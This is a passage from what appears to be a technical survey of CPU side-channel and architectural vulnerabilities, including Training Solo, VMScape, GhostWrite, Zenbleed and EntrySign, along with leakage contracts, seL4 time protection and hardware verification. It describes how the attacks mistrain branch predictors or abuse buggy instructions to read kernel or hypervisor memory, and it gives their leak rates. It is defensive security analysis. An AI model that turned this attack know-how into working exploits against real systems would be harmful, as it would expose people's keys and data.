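Most of the hardware defences rely on domain isolation, which means that whatever a program does to the predictor must not affect predictions in the kernel or in another program. In May 2025, Wiebing and Giuffrida showed in *Training Solo* that even perfect isolation is not enough. Their attacker trains the predictor indirectly, by choosing inputs that make the kernel's own code train it.

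One of their attacks uses filters, small programs that Linux accepts from any user to restrict what a process may ask of the kernel. Linux cannot simply turn filters off because container software and the Chrome browser depend on them. The attacker's data determines which way a filter's branches go, so the attacker can use the filter to create a chosen branch history from inside the kernel. If that history matches one that the kernel produced earlier on the way to a different branch, the processor may reuse that branch's destination. The attack read kernel memory at 1.7 kilobytes per second on Lunar Lake, the newest Intel generation tested.

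A second attack exploits a hardware flaw, Indirect Target Selection, that lets direct branches train predictions for indirect ones. The attack leaked 15 to 17 kilobytes per second on 10th- and 11th-generation Intel processors and found the administrator's password hash in 60 seconds on average. The flaw also breaks isolation, letting a virtual machine on a 10th-generation chip read its hypervisor's memory at 8.5 kilobytes per second. A separate flaw in Lunar Lake's performance cores also defeated the predictor barrier.

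A third attack needs two branches at addresses that the predictor confuses. Wiebing and Giuffrida found 149 suitable victim branches in Linux, each with an average of 39 possible partners. On a chip where a given pair collides with probability 1 in 2^22, the chance that a particular build of the kernel contains an exploitable pair is

149 × 39 / 2^22 ≈ 0.14%

The risk to any one machine is small, but an attacker with access to 5,000 machines, each with a different kernel layout, could expect about seven to be exploitable. Randomising the layout normally hinders attackers, but here it helps the attacker because each machine offers another chance at an exploitable layout.

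VUSec's *Training Solo* project page lists every Intel processor with eIBRS, and some Arm designs, as affected by the history-based attack. Intel issued microcode updates and a new instruction that acts as a barrier for branch history. Linux developers moved vulnerable branches to addresses where direct branches cannot train them. AMD said its existing defences suffice, and the tests support this, since its two latest processor generations do not speculate past indirect branches in the kernel.

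This is the most instructive of the Spectre attacks for anyone judging proofs about hardware. A chip maker could have stated domain isolation as a formal property and correctly proved that its design satisfies it. The kernel would still leak, because the property does not cover a kernel that trains its own predictor on an attacker's inputs. A small kernel should offer an attacker fewer useful branches than Linux, whose core contains about 11,000 indirect and 880,000 direct branches, but Wiebing and Giuffrida did not test a small kernel.

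### VMScape

On Linux, part of the hypervisor runs in the kernel, and another part, often a program called QEMU, runs as an ordinary process that emulates disks and other devices. Existing defences protected the kernel from a hostile guest virtual machine but left QEMU exposed. Graf, Rüegge and colleagues at ETH Zurich exploited this in September 2025 with an attack called VMScape. A guest on an AMD Zen 4 machine read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process, including disk encryption keys, at 32 bytes per second. The researchers found the underlying weaknesses on all AMD generations from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and on Intel's Coffee Lake. The abstract of their paper appears in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*.

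The ETH researchers note that earlier studies of attacks on virtualised systems assumed the attacker had already installed malware on the host. Kaspersky, a security company, comments that this makes little practical sense, because the damage would already be done. VMScape does not require malware on the host, so an attacker only needs to rent a virtual machine.

The fix is to issue a predictor barrier each time control passes from the guest to QEMU. Intel said in *VMSCAPE* (2025) that existing mitigations could address the problem and that its engineers were helping Linux apply them. AMD told reporters that it was preparing a security brief and a software fix, according to TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data*.

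### Interrupts and recycled code

Resetting the predictor does not help if an attacker can train it again before the kernel uses it. AMD's saferet leaves a gap of a few instructions between the reset and the return it protects. Trujillo and Yan found that the gap is long enough for an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its work and run a handler in the kernel. Any program can schedule timer interrupts, and with enough attempts some land in the gap. Running the handler then retrains the predictor.

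This interrupt injection leaked kernel memory on AMD's Zen 2 at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. It located the file of password hashes in 18 minutes, succeeding in five of ten attempts. On Intel chips, the researchers caused mispredictions in the kernel but did not build a complete attack. They told AMD and Intel in February 2026, and both confirmed the behaviour. AMD planned a kernel patch, which has reached Linux, according to Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back*. Intel paid a bounty but saw no need for a new defence, since practical exploitability "depends on many factors". Arm replied that it does not actively protect against this kind of leakage.

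VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (September 2026) concerns just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs and later reuse the memory for other code. The processor makes sure it never runs the old code by mistake, but it may keep the old branch predictions. An attacker can use a stale prediction to make the processor jump speculatively into the middle of the new code.

GraalVM is Oracle's system for running programs in several languages. In its strictest mode, it puts a mask before every memory access by untrusted code, to keep the access inside a sandbox even during speculation. A machine-checked proof could confirm that every access has its mask, but a stale prediction can still make the processor jump past the mask to the access. In VUSec's experiments, GraalVM's own background activity erased the predictions before anyone could exploit them, but the researchers doubt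 that this obstacle is fundamental.

The complete attack again targeted Linux's filters and leaked 8 bytes per second on recent Intel processors. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that it worked on a default installation of Ubuntu 24.04 and recovered a password hash in three to five minutes. VUSec also built a partial attack on Firefox, with an estimated rate of tens of bytes per second. Arm and AMD processors are also affected. The hardware vendors replied that software should use existing mechanisms such as the predictor barrier. Linux now issues the barrier on all cores when it reuses memory that held a filter, and Oracle has also deployed a fix.

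### Commercial RISC-V chips

Gerlach, Bognar and colleagues tested every out-of-order RISC-V processor on the market (SiFive's P550 and T-Head's C910 and C920) and found all of them vulnerable to Spectre, as they report in *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026). Many people had assumed that commercial RISC-V processors were too simple for such attacks. On the C910, the researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026).

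Compilers, operating systems and applications for RISC-V largely lack the defences that x86 and Arm gained in response to a decade of attacks. The instruction set also has no dedicated instruction for halting speculation, so Gerlach and colleagues measured which existing instructions happen to halt it on current chips. Programmers can use these for now, but the instruction set does not guarantee that they will work on future chips. Linux maintainers have accepted several of the researchers' patches, and both manufacturers are working on the findings.

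These results matter for verified software because RISC-V is a popular target for it. The xv6 proof, for example, uses a model of the RISC-V instruction set, and code that matches such a model exactly can still leak data on a C910.

### What the defences cost

A barrier slows a machine mostly after it has run, because the processor mispredicts branches until its predictor retrains. The slowdown therefore depends on how often the barrier runs. The VMScape fix typically reduces performance by about 1%, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* warns that workloads that switch often between the guest and QEMU will slow the most.

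For many other defences, the default settings reflect how much slowdown vendors will accept. Wiebing and Giuffrida describe the predictor barrier as slow when it runs on every entry to the kernel, so by default systems use it only when switching between programs or virtual machines. Retpoline and software clearing of the branch history have a "nontrivial overhead", and newer hardware mechanisms have replaced them where possible. Intel also offers a switch, off by default, that disables indirect-branch prediction in the kernel.

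These defaults suit buyers who want fast general-purpose machines. An operator who has already accepted the restrictions of a verified kernel may prefer to turn on the slower options. Those options would have blocked some of the attacks above before anyone published them, but not the bounds-check variant, which needs its own fences or masks.

### Do attackers use them?

Sceptics argue, with some justification on each point, that these attacks need code on the victim's machine, leak data slowly and rarely appear in real crimes.

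A Spectre attacker must run code on the target machine. This requirement protects machines that run only their owner's software, such as industrial controllers, but not browsers or cloud servers, which run other people's code. *Remote Spectre Attack Leaks Cloudflare Worker JWT* (Jungco, 2026) describes an attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' programs on shared machines. Researchers ran a program that used Spectre to steal an access token from another program on the same machine. Cloudflare already had a defence against such attacks, which moves suspicious programs into separate processes, but the researchers found the production version insufficient. Cloudflare has since strengthened it and added two further layers of isolation.

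An attack that leaks data slowly can still steal valuable secrets, because they are small. The table shows how long it would take, at the published rates, to read a 32-byte encryption key at a known address and to copy 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Attack and processor | Bytes per second | 32-byte key | 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Solo, Intel Rocket Lake | 17,000 | 2 milliseconds | 11 days |
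| Training Solo, Intel Lunar Lake | 1,700 | 19 milliseconds | 109 days |
| Spectre on RISC-V, T-Head C910 | 338 | 0.1 seconds | 18 months |
| VMScape, AMD Zen 4 | 32 | 1 second | 16 years |
| Branch Target Reuse, recent Intel | 8 | 4 seconds | 63 years |
| Interrupt injection, AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 | 6 seconds | 93 years |

The lower leak rates are too slow to copy a whole server's memory, but even the slowest attack can read a key in seconds once it has located the key. Finding the key takes most of the time. VMScape needed about 18 minutes in all to recover a disk-encryption key. The Branch Target Reuse attack found the password hash by following pointers from one kernel data structure to the next instead of scanning memory.

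The sceptics' best argument is that there are no known crimes involving Spectre-class attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Cloudflare found no indicators of active exploitation of its service over the past three years. That is one company's evidence about one service, and Spectre is hard to detect afterwards because it causes no crash and no forbidden access that a log would record. Still, if criminals were using these attacks widely, investigators would probably have traced some stolen data to them by now.

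A likely reason is that criminals have had easier options. Ordinary software bugs give an attacker complete control of a machine, work more reliably and require less knowledge of a particular processor. A verified stack removes many of those bugs, so criminals' preference for them on unverified systems is little reassurance to its operators. The expertise is also becoming easier to acquire. *ProcReverser* (2026) presents a team of AI agents for reverse-engineering processors, which is the slow first step in most of this research.

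## Proving that hardware leaks no more than it promises

Most Spectre defences block a known attack. A leakage contract instead lists everything a processor may reveal through timing while it runs a program. Programmers make sure their secrets don't affect anything on the list, and chip designers prove that the processor reveals nothing else through timing.

### What it means to satisfy a contract

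Reineke (2026) sets out the definition in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*. Let s be the starting contents of registers and memory, including the program. Running the program one instruction at a time, as the instruction set describes, produces a list of the items that the contract exposes, such as the address of each memory access. This list is the contract trace, C(s). The real processor also starts with something in its caches and predictors, which we can call u. The attacker trace, A(s, u), is what an attacker observes in each clock cycle, for example whether an instruction has just finished. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all s, s′ and u,

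C(s) = C(s′) implies A(s, u) = A(s′, u)

In other words, if two runs look the same under the contract, they also look the same to the attacker. Both runs start from the same u, because different initial cache contents could affect timing whatever the program does.

A simple processor might take one cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles to divide by any other number. A contract that exposes only the dividend fails for this processor because 0 ÷ 0 and 0 ÷ 42 have the same contract trace but take different numbers of cycles. A contract that exposes the divisor holds, as does one that exposes only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. The second is more useful to programmers because it lets them divide by a secret number that is always at least 2.

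### A program that is safe only without speculation

For years, cryptographers wrote "constant-time" code under an informal contract. It exposed the outcome of every branch, the address of every memory access and the inputs of instructions whose duration varies. The program below, adapted from Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026), in *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*, is safe under that contract:

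```
a[5] = secret;
// some work on a
i = 0;
while (i < 10) { a[i] = 7; i = i + 1; }
v = a[5];
table[v] = 0;
```

The loop overwrites the secret with a public value, 7, before the program uses `a[5]` to choose an address. Suppose `a` starts at address 1000 and `table` at address 2000, with one byte per entry. The comparison below shows what the contract exposes for two values of the secret, omitting operations on `a`. In the second and third rows, the processor wrongly predicts that the loop will end before its first pass.

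| Execution | Secret is 20 | Secret is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No speculation | Write 1005; ten passes of the loop; read 1005; write 2007 | The same |
| Loop skipped | Write 1005; condition true; read 1005; write 2020 | Write 1005; condition true; read 1005; write 2200 |
| Loop skipped, with the repair | Write 1005; condition true; read 1005; write 2000 | The same |

The first row contains no information about the secret, so a proof of constant-time behaviour succeeds. A speculative contract also exposes the addresses the processor uses after a misprediction, so the program is unsafe under that contract.

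The repair adds a flag that records whether i really reached 10 when the loop ended. If it did not, the program replaces v with 0, using arithmetic instead of a branch so that the processor has nothing to predict.

To check such code, Arranz-Olmos and colleagues rewrite the program so that the processor's guesses become an extra input chosen by the attacker. They prove that the original is safe with speculation exactly when the rewritten program is safe without it. Cryptographers can therefore keep using their existing constant-time tools. Two such tools found the leak in this example automatically, and a third was used to prove the repaired version safe. The main result covers wrongly predicted branches, and the paper discusses an extension to one other Spectre variant.

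### Dividing the proof between software and hardware

A contract splits the argument into two theorems. The software theorem shows that changing the secret data never changes the contract trace. The hardware theorem shows that the RTL satisfies the contract. Together they imply that changing the secrets never changes what the attacker observes.

With a shared contract, software can be verified without the details of the chip, and vice versa. Checking 20 programs against five chips directly would take 100 proofs, but checking each program and chip against the contract takes 25, and a new chip adds only one.

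Hardware designers cannot prevent every leak on their own. Reineke gives the example of a program that waits one second if a secret bit is set and 100 seconds if it is not, which leaks the bit on any reasonable processor. Programmers also need guarantees from the hardware, because they could not compute on secrets at all under a contract that lets the hardware leak every operand of every instruction.

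The software and hardware proofs must also use the same contract. HACL*, a formally verified cryptographic library, assumes that integer multiplication takes constant time. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) points out that this is false on some Arm and older x86 platforms. The library's proof remains valid, but it does not rule out this leak on those chips.

### Contracts for small open processors

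Writing a contract by hand requires detailed knowledge of the chip. Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*, automated the work with a tool called LeaSyn:

1. LeaSyn simulates many pairs of short programs on the RTL and records which pairs differ in timing.
2. From a menu of possible clauses, it picks a contract that accounts for every difference while separating as few harmless pairs as possible.
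3. It compares two copies of the circuit over a limited number of cycles, looking for a leak that the contract misses. If it finds one, it adds the case and returns to step 2.
4. It tries to prove the contract for runs of any length.

LeaSyn produced proven contracts for six RISC-V cores, each in under 48 hours. The cores have pipelines of only two or three stages, and the final proofs reused facts that researchers had worked out by hand for each design. Three of the cores leaked only control flow, meaning which instructions run. The other three were versions of Ibex, a production-quality embedded core, which also leaked whether a divisor was zero.

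The available clauses limit how precise a contract can be. One Ibex version had a cache with a single line, which reveals only whether successive accesses go to the same place. LeaSyn had no clause for this, so its contract treats the full address of every load as leaked, and 42% of the test pairs that the contract distinguishes look identical to the attacker. The contract is still safe to rely on, but it rules out some harmless programs.

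### Granite's proof of a pipelined core

LeaSyn's final proof assumes that the core computes correctly. Lau and colleagues used the Rocq proof assistant to prove correctness and the absence of timing leaks together for a four-stage processor with branch prediction and interrupts.

A processor can implement its instruction set correctly and still leak secrets, because the instruction set leaves it some freedom over when to respond to an interrupt. A chip that responds immediately if a secret bit is 1, and one instruction later if it is 0, leaks the bit. Granite therefore requires every such choice to depend only on public information.

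The proof compares the processor with a "shadow" copy that runs the same control logic on dummy data. The shadow copy receives only public inputs and whatever the contract exposes. If its timing matches the real core's in every cycle, the real core's timing can depend only on what the shadow copy received.

This work also uncovered a mistake in the contract, whose first version did not expose writes to two registers that configure interrupts. One of them holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, so a secret written there would affect which instructions run next. The researchers could not complete the proof until they added these writes to the contract. Earlier work on constant-time RISC-V software had missed the same leak, because nothing at the instruction-set level requires anyone to check for it.

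The final theorem is that when the compiled code of Salsa20, an encryption algorithm, runs on this core, the key and message do not affect the timing of the signals at the system's external interface. The theorem refers directly to the program and the circuit, so a mistake in the contract could not make it false.

The theorem still assumes that Rocq's proof checker is correct, that a 200-line translator correctly writes out the circuit in a standard hardware language, and that memory follows a simple model. That model lets response times depend on addresses but not on data, and nobody has proved that a real hierarchy of caches behaves this way. The core runs a single thread, supports only part of RISC-V and cannot modify its own instructions. The researchers confirmed that standard tools can turn the design into a circuit for a reprogrammable chip, but they did not test it in a complete system.

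### Closed commercial chips

Outside researchers don't have the RTL of Intel or Arm processors, so they cannot prove anything about it, but they can test the finished chip. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues, 2026) presents MALCOS, a tool that runs random programs on a chip and adds a clause to the contract whenever it finds a difference the contract doesn't explain.

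They ran 260 million tests on each of four Intel processors, which took about 20 hours per chip. The resulting contracts expose memory addresses, control flow, some information about divisions by zero, and the repeat count of string instructions. These contracts agree with published measurements of which instructions vary in duration. They tested only loads and stores on two Arm processors, and the contracts for those processors expose which cache line each access uses.

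A contract learned this way covers only the leaks that the tests triggered. Earlier research showed that the Arm Cortex-A53 can also reveal the position of an access within a cache line, but the MALCOS tests, run on two other Arm cores, did not show this effect. MALCOS also runs only ordinary programs, not kernel code, and cannot describe leaks that build up over several instructions. One of the Intel chips tested was from the Lunar Lake generation, on which the Training Solo attack reads kernel memory, and the learned contract could not have covered that attack.

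Manufacturers offer some limited promises. Arm and Intel processors have modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, and a RISC-V extension called Zkt always guarantees this for the instructions it lists. Reineke notes that none of these promises rules out timing differences caused by speculation. How to express these promises as precise leakage contracts is still an open question.

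The table compares these results with others from Reineke's survey.

| Method | Most complex processor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LeaSyn | Ibex, two stages | Contract found and proved |
| Granite | Four-stage core with branch prediction | Contract and correctness proved |
| Contract Shadow Logic | Simple out-of-order core | Contract proved, with correctness assumed |
| VeloCT | BOOM, a more complex out-of-order core | List of instructions proved safe for secrets, with no branches or memory accesses on it |
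| Earlier synthesis from tests | CVA6, six stages | Contract without proof |
| MALCOS | Current Intel laptop processors | Contract without proof |

The guarantees get weaker as the processors get larger. Reineke thinks commercial chips are probably too complex for even their own designers to verify with today's methods. One alternative is to design a fast processor around a contract from the start, but there is no established method for this yet.

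### Leaks that the contract does not name

Each of these theorems also depends on what the attacker is assumed to observe. LeaSyn's attacker sees when instructions finish, and Granite's sees the digital signals at the edge of the system. Neither measures the chip's power consumption, so a core can satisfy its timing contract and still leak a key through its power consumption.

Evaluators should therefore read the definition of A as carefully as the list of clauses. If an attacker can observe something that A omits, the theorem does not cover it. The clauses can also permit too much leakage. A contract that allows a chip to leak all memory addresses is easy to satisfy, but it does not protect software that uses a secret key to look up table entries.

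### Compilers that defend against wrong predictions

Most programs do not follow the constant-time rules, so a proof that requires them is of little use for a browser or an office suite. A verified compiler can give any program a weaker guarantee, that the protected version leaks no more with speculation than the original would leak without speculation. *Triosecuris* (Baumann, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a defence against three Spectre variants, which exploit mispredicted branches, indirect calls and returns.

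The method extends the flag-and-mask repair shown earlier. Before an indirect call, the program stores the intended destination in a register. The function that receives the call compares this value with its own address. In normal execution the two always match, so a mismatch means the processor has mispredicted the call's destination. If they differ, the program sets the flag, and every address or branch condition that could leak becomes a harmless constant. Returns get a similar check.

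Software checks alone would not be enough, because a wrong prediction could make the processor jump past them. Triosecuris relies on CET, a feature of recent Intel processors that stops execution if an indirect call lands anywhere other than a marked entry point. According to Intel's documentation, this also holds during speculation on some current processors.

The proof, about 6,800 lines of Rocq, uses simplified programming languages and an idealised model of CET. It also assumes that a wrongly predicted return can only lead to an instruction just after a call, which requires a particular processor setting and a kernel that refills the return predictor whenever it switches programs. Such assumptions do not always hold on real chips, as the faulty microcode in Intel's predictor barrier showed. Baumann and colleagues have not yet built the defence into a production compiler, so nobody knows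 how much it would slow programs down.

### Time protection in seL4

All the methods above protect programs whose developers want to keep their secrets. An operating system also has to confine programs that leak on purpose. A malicious program with access to a secret can send it out one bit at a time by either filling part of the cache or leaving it alone, and a cooperating program can read each bit by timing its own memory accesses. The kernel has to prevent this, because the developer of a malicious program won't follow coding rules meant to stop leaks.

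seL4's approach is time protection. It divides programs into security domains and prevents each domain from affecting the timing of the others. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains the principle: the system must either partition every piece of shared hardware state or reset it between domains.

The larger caches, outside the core, can be partitioned by "colouring". The physical address of a piece of memory determines which part of the cache it can occupy, so the kernel gives each domain addresses that map to different parts. This does not work for the small caches and predictors inside the core. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) adds that a single program usually needs most of that space anyway, so dividing it would cost too much speed. The kernel resets this state instead, each time it switches domains:

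1. The outgoing domain's time slice ends. The slices have fixed lengths and a fixed order.
2. The kernel flushes the core's caches and predictors, leaving them in a fixed state.
3. The kernel waits until a fixed time, chosen to allow for the slowest possible switch.
4. The next domain starts.

The kernel must wait because the length of the switch depends on what the previous domain did. If the slowest switch takes 50 microseconds and this one took 20, the kernel waits another 30, so the next domain's starting time gives no information about the previous domain.

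This protects domains from each other, but it doesn't protect programs within the same domain from each other. A web page's script and the browser that runs it would need separate domains or some other defence.

### What x86 and Arm lacked

Qian Ge tested time protection on x86 and Arm processors for a 2019 thesis. According to Sison, all of them lacked instructions to flush many parts of the core's state. Some of those parts could not be switched off either, which left timing channels that no operating system could close. On x86, flushing the innermost cache required flushing every other cache too, which is very slow. None of the processors could wait in hardware until a fixed time, although waiting in software worked well in Ge's measurements.

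Where a flush instruction was missing, Ge sometimes had the kernel load known data into a cache to push out its old contents. This can work in practice, but the seL4 team found it infeasible to verify. A proof would have to model exactly how each cache chooses which line to evict, and manufacturers are unlikely to disclose that.

### fence.t and the Cheshire platform

The RISC-V instruction set is open to extension, so researchers at ETH Zurich and UNSW Sydney added an instruction called fence.t (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022, *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*). It clears the vulnerable state inside the core and makes the time a switch takes independent of what ran before. The researchers tested it with an experimental version of seL4 on CVA6, an open-source core that runs instructions in order.

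Out-of-order processors have much more state to clear, spread throughout the core. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) clear this state by combining software with existing hardware mechanisms on OpenC910, the open-source version of the C910 core that appeared among the Spectre-vulnerable RISC-V chips. They report full protection against timing channels in the core, with a performance overhead of 1.0%. OpenC910 is much larger than any processor in the table with a fully proved contract, but the evidence for its protection comes from experiments.

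Cheshire, a research platform built around CVA6, combines fence.t with a last-level cache that the kernel can partition. The kernel can choose the size of each partition, whereas colouring wastes memory because it offers only a limited number of equal, fixed portions. The kernel can also flush one partition without disturbing the rest, which gives it a verifiable way to clear from the cache the small amount of data that domains must share, such as some of the kernel's own.

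Ordinary processors do not yet offer all this. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* page states that complete time protection is impossible on current hardware. A RISC-V task group is considering adding fence.t to the instruction set.

### How far the Isabelle proof has come

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) sets out to extend seL4's confidentiality proof to timing, building on the version of the kernel that already gives domains fixed time slices. The proof has to show that the kernel partitions, flushes and waits as required, but it does not need to calculate any durations. It assumes that the hardware operations work as described.

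The hardest part concerns the memory that the kernel touches. While serving one domain, the kernel must not touch addresses belonging to another, because that would change the other domain's part of the cache. The team first tried adding a running record of touched addresses to the kernel's abstract specification. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) explains why this failed. Many existing proofs rely on nothing changing, but the record changes in more than 125 places, and more than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired others. The C code also touches addresses that do not appear in the abstract specification.

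Work stopped when the project's funding ran out and resumed in 2025 with German government money. That year, Liang demonstrated another proof method on a small part of the kernel in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* and argued that it would scale to the rest. Sison reported at the September 2026 seL4 Summit that a change of approach had removed the main cause of the breakages. Verification was still under way at that point.

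The first theorem will cover domains that do not communicate at all. The team has already implemented one-way communication on Cheshire and plans to verify it later. The theorem will also assume that fence.t clears everything it should. PlanV, a company in Munich, is due to verify this in the hardware design.

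## Processor bugs and proofs that a design obeys its instruction set

An architectural bug makes a chip do something its instruction set forbids. This is a more basic failure than the one leakage contracts address, where the chip computes the right results but reveals something through its timing. *RISCover*, by Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, points out that architectural bugs often let an attacker do more than read data, and more reliably than Spectre allows. They also undermine software proofs that don't involve timing.

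### GhostWrite

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that 41,018 lines of the xv6 proof show that any user program runs safely behind its page table. No such result can hold on T-Head's XuanTie C910 while the chip's vector extension, whose instructions process many values at once, is switched on. A few of these instructions treat a virtual address as a physical one and skip the page tables. Any program can use them to write a chosen byte anywhere in memory, including the kernel's code and the registers that control attached devices.

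Thomas and colleagues found this bug, called GhostWrite, on the C910 and the C920. Their attack gained administrator rights in under a second on all three boards they tried. A second attack, which rewrote page tables to read memory, took 32 to 94 seconds and succeeded in all 20 attempts. At the time, the cloud company Scaleway was renting out machines with the C910.

x86 makers can often repair a processor with new microcode, but these RISC-V chips have none to update. The only remedy is to disable the vector extension, as Linux does from version 6.14, and this slows memory copying by up to 33%. The same research turned up a sequence of ordinary instructions that freezes T-Head's smaller C906 until somebody restarts it. For that bug there is no remedy at all, as Michely (2024), in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*, also reports.

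### Zenbleed

Zenbleed affected AMD's Zen 2 processors. Programs running on the same core share a pool of storage for vector registers. To save space, the processor marks a register as zero and releases its storage for other uses. Ormandy (2023) explains in *CVE-2023-20593* that the processor sometimes did this after a wrong guess about which instructions to run. It then removed the mark, but another program might already have put its own data in the released storage, and the register now showed that data.

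Zenbleed starts with speculation, like Spectre, but it leaves the stolen data in a register that the attacker can read directly. The attack needed no privileges and worked across virtual machines. SecurityWeek's *AMD CPU Vulnerability ‘Zenbleed’ Can Expose Sensitive Information* gives its speed as about 30 kb per core per second, which Ormandy found fast enough to capture passwords as users logged in. AMD released a microcode patch. Operators could also avoid the bug by setting a control bit, though this might slow the processor.

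### Sinkclose, EntrySign and StackWarp

Some processor bugs are useful only to an attacker who already controls the kernel. x86 chips have a System Management Mode, which firmware uses and which has more power than the kernel or hypervisor. Firmware locks this mode's settings at startup, but on AMD chips a feature kept for compatibility with an older way of managing memory let an attacker bypass the lock, as Dark Reading's *AMD issues updates for silicon level SinkClose flaw* describes. According to IOActive's *AMD Sinkclose* (2024), the flaw seems to have gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. AMD's *SMM Lock Bypass* lists firmware updates for the affected products and, for EPYC server chips, microcode that a running system can load.

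A verified kernel blocks the usual way to exploit Sinkclose by never giving programs kernel-level access. It does not protect against malware that someone who controlled the machine earlier left in System Management Mode, where the kernel cannot inspect it. That is a reason to be careful with second-hand and previously rented servers.

EntrySign broke the mechanism AMD uses to repair its other bugs. Before loading a microcode update, the processor condenses it into a short value and checks that AMD signed that value. This is safe only if nobody can construct a different update with the same short value. AMD used CMAC, which does not guarantee this against someone who knows its key, because they can calculate a correction that cancels out any change, but every processor has to contain the key. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google researchers,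 who found that the key in an old Zen 1 chip was the example printed in a public US standard, and that AMD reused it until at least Zen 4.

With the key, the researchers could make processors accept forged updates, so an attacker with administrator rights could change what instructions do, which would invalidate any model of the hardware. AMD's fix switches to a secure function, but Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating-system update cannot deliver the whole repair. The owner has to install new firmware from the computer's manufacturer. Without it, machines with Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors cannot load microcode in the new format and stay on the last compatible release, from October 2025. They therefore also miss any later microcode repairs. According to AMD, customers who rent its encrypted virtual machines can check for the fix through attestation.

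For those customers the hypervisor is a potential attacker, and a proof about their own kernel does little to protect them from it. In January 2026 CISPA, a German research centre, announced StackWarp, a processor bug that a malicious hypervisor could exploit. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* says the hypervisor could set an undocumented control bit and corrupt the stack pointer, the register that locates a program's working data, inside a protected guest. The CISPA researchers used the bug to bypass authentication. AMD has released microcode patches.

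Manufacturers publish lists of known bugs, some of which are never fixed in silicon. *Intel Confirms Hyper-Threading Flaw Across Multiple CPU Generations, No Fix Planned* (TechPowerUp, 5 December 2026) reports Intel's latest bug, which can delay a program when two programs share a core. Delay alone does not violate the instruction set, but it matters to a proof that relies on deadlines.

### Random testing

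Researchers found both GhostWrite and Zenbleed by fuzzing, or running large numbers of random tests. Thomas and colleagues ran the same short random programs on eight RISC-V processors from three makers and investigated every difference in the results. They relied only on the rule that an instruction must have the same effect on every processor that supports it, so they did not need the chips' source code.

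Testing found GhostWrite within the first second. Eight of 1,283 possible instructions were broken, and they misbehaved with any operands, so even a uniformly random choice would hit one about once every 160 tries. Bugs that depend on particular data are much harder to find this way. An instruction with two 64-bit inputs has 2^128 possible input pairs, and trying them all would take about 10^26 years at 59,205 instructions per second, the fastest rate the researchers reached on one core. Comparing chips also misses any mistake that they all share.

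Chip makers do much of their random testing before manufacture, on a simulation of the RTL, which is far slower than testing a finished chip. In simulation, the open-source version of the C910 ran at 26 instructions per second. Thomas and colleagues tested it and the open-source C906 for 14 days with a leading RTL fuzzer and found neither GhostWrite nor the freeze. The fuzzer could not have found GhostWrite, because the published source leaves out the vector extension that the real C910 contains.

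### Bounded checking and full proof

Bounded model checking is more thorough than random testing because it considers every possible input over a fixed number of clock cycles. It either finds a violation of a stated property or shows that none exists within that limit. Suppose a processor mishandles one instruction whenever a 32-bit cycle counter wraps round to zero. At a billion cycles per second, the counter first wraps 4.3 seconds after reset, so a check of the first 100 cycles would miss the bug.

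A full proof has no such limit. It starts from a formal specification of the instruction set, often written in Sail, a language designed for this purpose. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) describes such a specification as the bridge between compiler proofs and hardware proofs. The hardware proof then establishes refinement, meaning that the specification allows everything the RTL can do.

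The difficulty is that a modern processor works on several instructions at once, while the specification runs them one at a time. Let h be the complete state of the hardware in one clock cycle, and let α(h) be the registers and memory as a programmer would see them, counting only completed instructions. The proof also needs an invariant, a condition that rules out internal states the hardware can never reach. A typical proof shows that:

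1. The invariant holds at reset, and α then gives a valid starting state.
2. If the invariant holds in one cycle, it holds in the next.
3. If the invariant holds in h and the next state is h′, then either α(h′) = α(h), because no instruction completed, or the specification allows α(h) to become α(h′) in one or more steps.

Together these conditions cover runs of any length. The counter bug would violate the third one in a single cycle, because the proof must consider every value the counter can reach, including the last before it wraps. GhostWrite would violate it too, because the instruction writes to a memory address that the specification does not allow it to touch.

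Finding the invariant takes skilled work, and the specification has to be complete. *Formal Security Verification of Hardware* (Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues, 2023) reports that many companies consider the effort prohibitive, particularly because it must cover every peripheral on the chip as well as the processor. Even then, engineers usually state properties for one module at a time and can miss faults in how modules interact. *Microarchitectures as Root-of-Trust in Computing Systems* (Kunz and Stoffel) recommends verifying security properties directly instead of the whole function of a design. This takes less effort but does not establish that the chip computes correctly, which the software proof depends on.

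### Systems proved from application to circuit

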